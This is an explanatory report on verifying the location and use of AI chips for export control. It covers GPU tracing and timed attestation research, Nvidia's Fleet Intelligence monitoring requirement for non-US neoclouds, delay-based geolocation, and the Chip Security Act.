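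Each time a program starts a GPU routine, WarpGuard records a fingerprint of the routine's code, the number of threads, and the place in the program that started it. It also traces the path the GPU takes through the code. A separate verifier compares these records with a reference model prepared in advance. In a test, WarpGuard detected an attack that redirected a GPU routine to code it should never have run.

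A regulator could use such a record to check whether a chip had run only approved routines. But WarpGuard is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the operating system, the driver, CUDA or its own recording software, and an ordinary owner controls all four. It would have to run inside a protected virtual machine to be of much use against the owner. Lindenmeier and colleagues see it as a complement to such environments, which isolate a program but don't keep an audit trail.

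The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded computer far smaller than a training cluster. When it traced every block of code, eight AI models took 15.5 to 120 times as long to run. Tracing only whole functions reduced this to 1.9 to 6.9 times as long. Even at 1.9, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would do the work of about 5,300. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code, and the designers would like future GPUs to have tracing hardware instead.

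WarpGuard also does not cover routines compiled while a program is running. PyTorch uses Triton to compile routines this way, so much ordinary AI work would be missing from the reference model. The prototype does not yet compare launches with an approved list automatically, and instead prints a summary for a person to check.

### Timed puzzles for untrusted machines

Monfared and colleagues took a different approach in February 2026. They argue that researchers have broken protected environments too often for a regulator to depend on them, and they looked for signs of GPU use that do not require trusting the host or the firmware. They describe four settings:

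- **Nothing trusted:** the owner may have altered both the host and the GPU's firmware.
- **Protected host only:** the host has a trusted execution environment, but the GPU may give false answers.
- **Confidential Computing:** host and GPU use the vendor's secure channel, which still does not provide a full account of how the GPU is used.
- **Trusted host:** the host is secure, for instance because it resists tampering, but the GPU is not.

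They concentrate on the case where nothing is trusted. An outside challenger sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and times it. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. They built four versions:

| Measurement | What the GPU does | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until a scrambled result falls below a threshold, as in mining | Other work is competing for its cores or memory |
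| Delay function | Squares large numbers over and over, each step needing the previous result | Other work is using its general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices and repeats until a result passes a threshold | AI work is using its tensor cores |
| Memory test | Computes a hash from a large block of random data stored in its memory | Something has pushed the data out to the host |

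If a GPU solving the hash puzzle makes *R* guesses a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait for an answer is 1/(*Rp*) seconds. Giving half its capacity to another job doubles the average, but individual waits vary so much that one slow answer is weak evidence of another job. Monfared and colleagues therefore add up the waits for at least 20 puzzles and compare the total with a statistical threshold.

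Their formula implies a fairly imprecise test. Suppose the regulator sets the threshold so that a GPU working at exactly the minimum rate fails 5% of the time. With 20 puzzles, a GPU at half that rate would still pass about 7% of the time, even with no network delays. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs at the minimum rate, each round would produce about 500 false alarms. Using more puzzles would reduce both kinds of error but occupy the GPU for longer.

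The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100, Monfared and colleagues stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data and requested a hash at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. The hash came back more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the block was in the GPU's memory than when it was in the host's, which made the two locations easy to tell apart. When they also ran Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large to fit beside the block, part of the data spilled into host memory and the hashes took noticeably longer.

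This test used little extra power and barely slowed other programs, while the three kinds of puzzle, which have to run continuously, noticeably slowed legitimate work. But the test's 60-gigabyte block fills three-quarters of an H100's memory, which an honest laboratory could hardly spare on chips it was using for large models. The test would suit chips that a country had declared idle under a treaty, since their memory would not be needed for other work.

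Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set thresholds for particular hardware or measure rates of false alarms and missed detections. They say their results indicate use but lack the certainty of a cryptographic proof. An owner could also adapt to the tests, and response times might leak information about private work.

To stop the owner from sending the puzzles elsewhere, Monfared and colleagues propose a numerical fingerprint that identifies the GPU's model but not the individual chip. An owner with undeclared H100s could therefore use those to solve the puzzles meant for the declared ones, which matters a good deal for treaties. They accept this limit in their design. The tests also fail open, so a smuggler would have no reason to take part.

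### From one broken machine to thousands

One successful attack shows that a protection can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same failure would cost an owner with thousands of chips.

| Finding | Access needed | Reported cost | Consequence | Effect on a rule against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory faults on the RTX A6000 (Lin and colleagues) | An ordinary user's program | No special equipment | Control of GPU memory and the host | Little, because the owner already has this control |
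| Theft from Nvidia, 2022 | Nvidia's internal network | Unknown | Leaked code and Windows signing certificates | None directly, but a stolen firmware key could defeat the rule |
| Current Intel and AMD servers (Chuang and colleagues) | Physical | Under $1,000 | False reports about protected virtual machines | Defeats a rule that depends on those reports |
| Older AMD servers (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) | Code running on outdated firmware | Not given | Loss of the root attestation secret | Defeats a rule that depends on the processor's reports |

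The $1,000 for TEE.fail covers only equipment, not the skilled work behind the first success or the labour, downtime and damaged parts that an owner would face in repeating it. Suppose each server took a technician two days at $1,000 a day. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, so labour would cost $25 million, or $250 a GPU. That is still cheap compared with the chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

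The owner might not have to repeat the attack, because a key extracted from one processor can sign false reports for other machines. A regulator who accepted any valid Intel signature would not notice. If the regulator registered every processor and rejected any identity that appeared on two servers at once, the owner would need a separate key for each server. The cost per chip therefore depends partly on how carefully the regulator checks the reports, which a laboratory attack on a single machine cannot measure.

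Physical attacks on the GPU itself would probably cost more. Gu and colleagues expect that opening a modern GPU's package to probe it would be difficult and carry a high chance of destroying the chip, but they give no cost figure. Estimating the cost at scale would require repeating one attack on perhaps fifty machines and recording the hours, failures and broken parts, which none of these studies did.

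## Monitoring software installed by the chip's owner

To track its chips abroad, Nvidia has chosen Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program that the owner installs on the host and can remove. It is much simpler than the protected machines that security researchers attack. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the program for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States.

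The owner controls Fleet Intelligence, like any other host software, and can remove it. But the program does not slow or block the chip, so removing it gives the owner no extra computing power. Some of the data it sends also carries a signature that the host cannot produce.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

On a server with Blackwell GPUs, the process is as follows, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the service:

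1. The owner installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. This requires administrator rights, as NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* specifies.
2. The agent collects data about the machine, including its power use, temperature, memory errors, how busy the GPUs are, and the state of NVLink and the network. It streams the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, the agent requests evidence from each GPU. The evidence consists of measurements, which are in effect fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and configuration.
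4. The GPU signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia's certificates vouch for.
5. The agent forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the start-up firmware.
6. The service passes or fails the GPU. The owner sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as a report.

The agent is read-only and changes nothing on the host or the GPU, so a GPU that fails the comparison keeps running as before.

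Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. An owner could use the same code to build an agent that sends invented temperatures. An altered agent would not help with step 4, because it would still need the GPU's signature.

The table separates what an owner could hold back from what an owner could falsify.

| Information | Where it comes from | Could the owner withhold it? | Could the owner forge it? |
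|---|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, activity and errors | Programs on the host | Yes | Yes |
| Driver version and other host software | Programs on the host | Yes | Yes |
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU | The GPU, with its signature | Yes | Not without the chip's key |
| Identity and firmware of a Hopper GPU | Programs on the host | Yes | Yes |
| Number of GPUs the company holds | The owner's choice of where to install the agent | Yes | Only downwards, where the GPUs attest |

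An owner who wanted to hide 500 GPUs could leave the agent off the servers that contain them. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the GPUs that report with its sales records, which are least reliable for chips that have passed through several resellers.

Signed evidence also has to be recent, so verifiers normally send a random number for the chip to sign along with its measurements. Without that number, an owner could save Monday's evidence and submit it on Friday, after shipping the GPU abroad.

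Passing attestation shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia recognises, but not what the GPU is computing or for whom. The GPU would probably still pass if its owner had altered the kernel module, because the measurements come from the GPU, not the host.

### The gap on Hopper chips

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre GPU, but attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the agent collects ordinary monitoring data, none of it signed by the GPU. A neocloud that rented out only H100s could run the agent as required, but a regulator would still have to rely on the data its servers reported.

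The H100 has an identity key and can sign a report in Confidential Computing mode, but the installation guide limits Fleet Intelligence's attestation to systems outside that mode. The gap is therefore probably due to Nvidia's choice of what to support, not a lack of hardware. If so, an update might close it, but owners would have to install the update.

### From an optional dashboard to a requirement

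Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". It was aimed at data-centre operators who wanted to find overheating servers, failing parts and wasted electricity. After that summer's dispute with China, Nvidia repeated in the announcement that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN were among the early users. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

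Customers seem to have faced pressure before the formal requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds, to fight smuggling and diversion. It described the program as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

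The announcement came in the week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the measures as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Reuters presented Fleet Intelligence as new tracking technology to counter the diversion of high-end chips. The software was already a year old, and only its purpose and the obligation to use it had changed.

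Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It gave no total for comparison, but 100,000 is small for the industry. A single leading training cluster can contain that many, and Nvidia's own cloud business runs hundreds of thousands.

Voltgrid News also reported that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive the data outside audits. If the requirement excludes Hopper, a large group of powerful chips will go unmonitored, but if Hopper is included, Nvidia will have to accept unsigned data.

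The requirement, as Nvidia announced it, also applies only to neoclouds. The smuggler who had 2,400 chips delivered to a shell company in Malaysia could have avoided the requirement by claiming to buy them for the company's own use.

### Measuring distance by delay

A signed firmware report identifies the GPU but not the country it is in. Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence does not explain how the service determines a GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reported that the service uses data from the server and communication delays.

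Timing a chip's reply to a distant server, as in the scheme CNAS describes, gives a firm upper limit on distance. In a secure version, the server sends a random number for the chip to sign and return. If the round trip takes *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds a signal can make a round trip of 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km. CNAS's figure of 1,500 km for the same delay uses the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond. That limit is more cautious because radio links come close to that speed.

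Suppose a regulator has a server in Singapore and wants to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, has gone to China. The southern coast of China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to travel there and back at the speed of light, and about 20 over fibre. A chip in Johor, a few dozen kilometres away, could reply in a few milliseconds, so it would easily pass the check even if the network were slower than usual.

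The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, which adds only 1.4 milliseconds to a round trip over fibre, and ordinary congestion can add more. Uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign its answer also makes the estimate less precise, because each millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance over fibre. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. That accuracy would require the regulator to know the delay to within about a third of a millisecond.

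The host relays these messages but cannot forge the chip's signature, and the random number prevents the host from preparing an answer in advance. If the owner puts a computer in Singapore to receive the question, that computer still has to get the answer from the chip. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, that takes at least 17 milliseconds.

The host can still delay the reply or withhold it. A delay only makes the chip look farther away. If no reply arrives, the regulator doesn't learn where the chip is, but does learn that something has changed.

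This depends on the GPU signing the same message that the server times. If the agent answers the timed message and the GPU's signed evidence arrives separately, the delay gives only the location of a computer that the owner controls. Blackwell GPUs already sign evidence on request, so Nvidia has most of what it needs to make the GPU sign the timed message. But the GPU would have to sign within a short and predictable time, which a daily firmware check does not require.

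Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip, as CSET points out. A Chinese company, for example, can rent a GPU in Malaysia without moving it. The check also fails if an attacker extracts the chip's key, as researchers did with server processors from Intel and AMD.

### Why a company would leave the software running

The chip's owner can easily remove Fleet Intelligence, and doing so doesn't affect the GPU. But a neocloud that removes it may face consequences from Nvidia, which it depends on for new chips, updates and repairs.

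*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes one of Nvidia's partners, International Computer Concepts, on the requirement. The Illinois company, which has a regional base in Malaysia, sells to customers who now face extra US checks. Richard Rudometkin, its head of global sales, said that if promising to install the software helped get orders approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

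Nvidia also reportedly requires neoclouds to name their customers, and state how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips to them, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. It declined to comment and has not published these terms.

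In a hypothetical case, a neocloud could make an extra $20 million by secretly selling 1,000 of its GPUs to a forbidden buyer, and each yearly delivery from Nvidia earns it $30 million. If it would lose one delivery when caught, the sale is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. If it would lose three deliveries, a 23% chance of getting caught is enough to make the sale unprofitable on average. A shell company set up to place a single order has no later deliveries to lose, so the threat of withholding them would not deter it.

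Nvidia's leverage also depends on its chips being scarce. Faisal notes that demand for them still exceeds supply, so which neoclouds grow depends on how Nvidia allocates them. If supply catches up, or if more companies come to see AMD's chips as an acceptable alternative, a neocloud that dislikes the software will find it easier to buy elsewhere.

Customer lists show who is renting the chips, which location checks miss. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. According to Faisal, foreign data centres now need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If these are the points that US export rules use to rate single chips, an H100 counts for about 15,800, and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Fleet Intelligence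 could confirm that the 760 GPUs are in Malaysia and busy, but the tenant's name has to come from the neocloud's records.

### When a chip stops reporting

Reporting software can be useful even against someone who switches it off. In the Malaysian case, an inspector who returned six months after the smuggler shipped the chips to China would have found them gone. Daily checks would have shown that the 2,400 chips had stopped reporting within a day of leaving. Nvidia could not have recovered them, but it could have refused the reseller's next order and told the authorities while the shipment was still in transit.

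Servers go offline for repairs, moves and network faults, so a silent chip has not necessarily been smuggled. If 1% of the servers in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs are offline on an ordinary day, 1,000 GPUs are silent for innocent reasons. Three hundred servers disappearing from one building would still stand out. A thief who removed two servers a week could go unnoticed for much longer because the missing servers could be mistaken for ones under repair, so somebody has to check on each server that stays silent beyond a set time. Nvidia could do this through the site visits it promises, if it made them promptly.

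Speed is the other main advantage. Nvidia offers the agent for chips that customers already own, and according to the installation guide it works with drivers from version 510 onwards, a version that predates the first open kernel modules. By contrast, the designers of guarantee processors expect to need one to four years just to get the hardware into new chips. A government that wants information about chip locations in 2027 will have to get it from existing chips, mostly through software that the owners agree to run.

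### Doubts about feasibility and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill that would require chip tracking and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

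Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and his is the only account of those conversations. But Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes his account more believable, since a company would be unlikely to require its customers to prove their chips' locations with a tool that could not do so. Nvidia's representatives and the association could also both have been right, because the association may have had a harder task in mind. It represents many chip makers, some of whose products may have no suitable identity key. It may also have been considering a check that could withstand a government's engineers, which is much harder to build than one that works when the owner cooperates.

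Voltgrid News, drawing on a report in Tech Times, noted that adversaries with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. On Hopper, false data from the host may be enough, while on Blackwell they would need to attack the chip's key or exploit a flaw in how Nvidia measures the delay.

Another weakness is that Nvidia sells the chips, writes the agent, sets the reference values and decides whether a GPU passes. It loses revenue if it cuts off a customer. The agent's code is public, so outsiders can examine what data leaves the server, but not how Nvidia's service judges it. A regulator could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by using its own servers to time replies and by checking the signatures itself.

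Safeguards against smugglers also burden honest buyers. Rudometkin supported them but worried about "vilifying an entire region". His customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks and now had to go through more. He could not yet tell whether the new rules would reduce sales or only delay them.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that Nvidia can relax at any time. The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking a legal requirement. The bill as introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. Exporters would also have to report promptly if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill's supporters in Congress said at the time that the necessary technology already existed.

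The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), an essay whose writer claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to act. Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The mechanism would have to work only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

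The revised text defines a chip security mechanism as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. All four count equally, although they differ greatly in who can remove them. A program such as Fleet Intelligence could therefore satisfy the law if the department considered its results reliable, and so could regular audits at the buyer's premises, which require no technology in the chip.

Newsroom America describes three of the options as inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chip in reply to a ping. A company's attestation is a written declaration that depends on the company's honesty, unlike the signed report that a GPU produces. The ping is the most demanding of the three. Rehman points out that the bill requires only one of the listed options and lets the Commerce Department choose which, so it could lead to timed checks signed inside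 the chip or to little more than paperwork.

Rehman's main objection concerns the audits, which the text calls "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can hide chips beforehand, or bring some back. Nuclear inspectors therefore make some visits at random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are much too long and assumes that pressure from the industry extended them. The deadlines are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

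Daily reports from the host would make scheduled audits harder to cheat. An owner who moved attesting GPUs away before a visit would have to explain why they stopped reporting, and GPUs borrowed to fill the racks would not have the expected identities. The committee's text does not require both reports and audits, because a single mechanism satisfies it.

In mid-November 2026 Congress was considering adding the Act and two other chip-security bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December. If they keep the committee's one-year limit and the bill becomes law that month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to decide whether software on the owner's server is enough.
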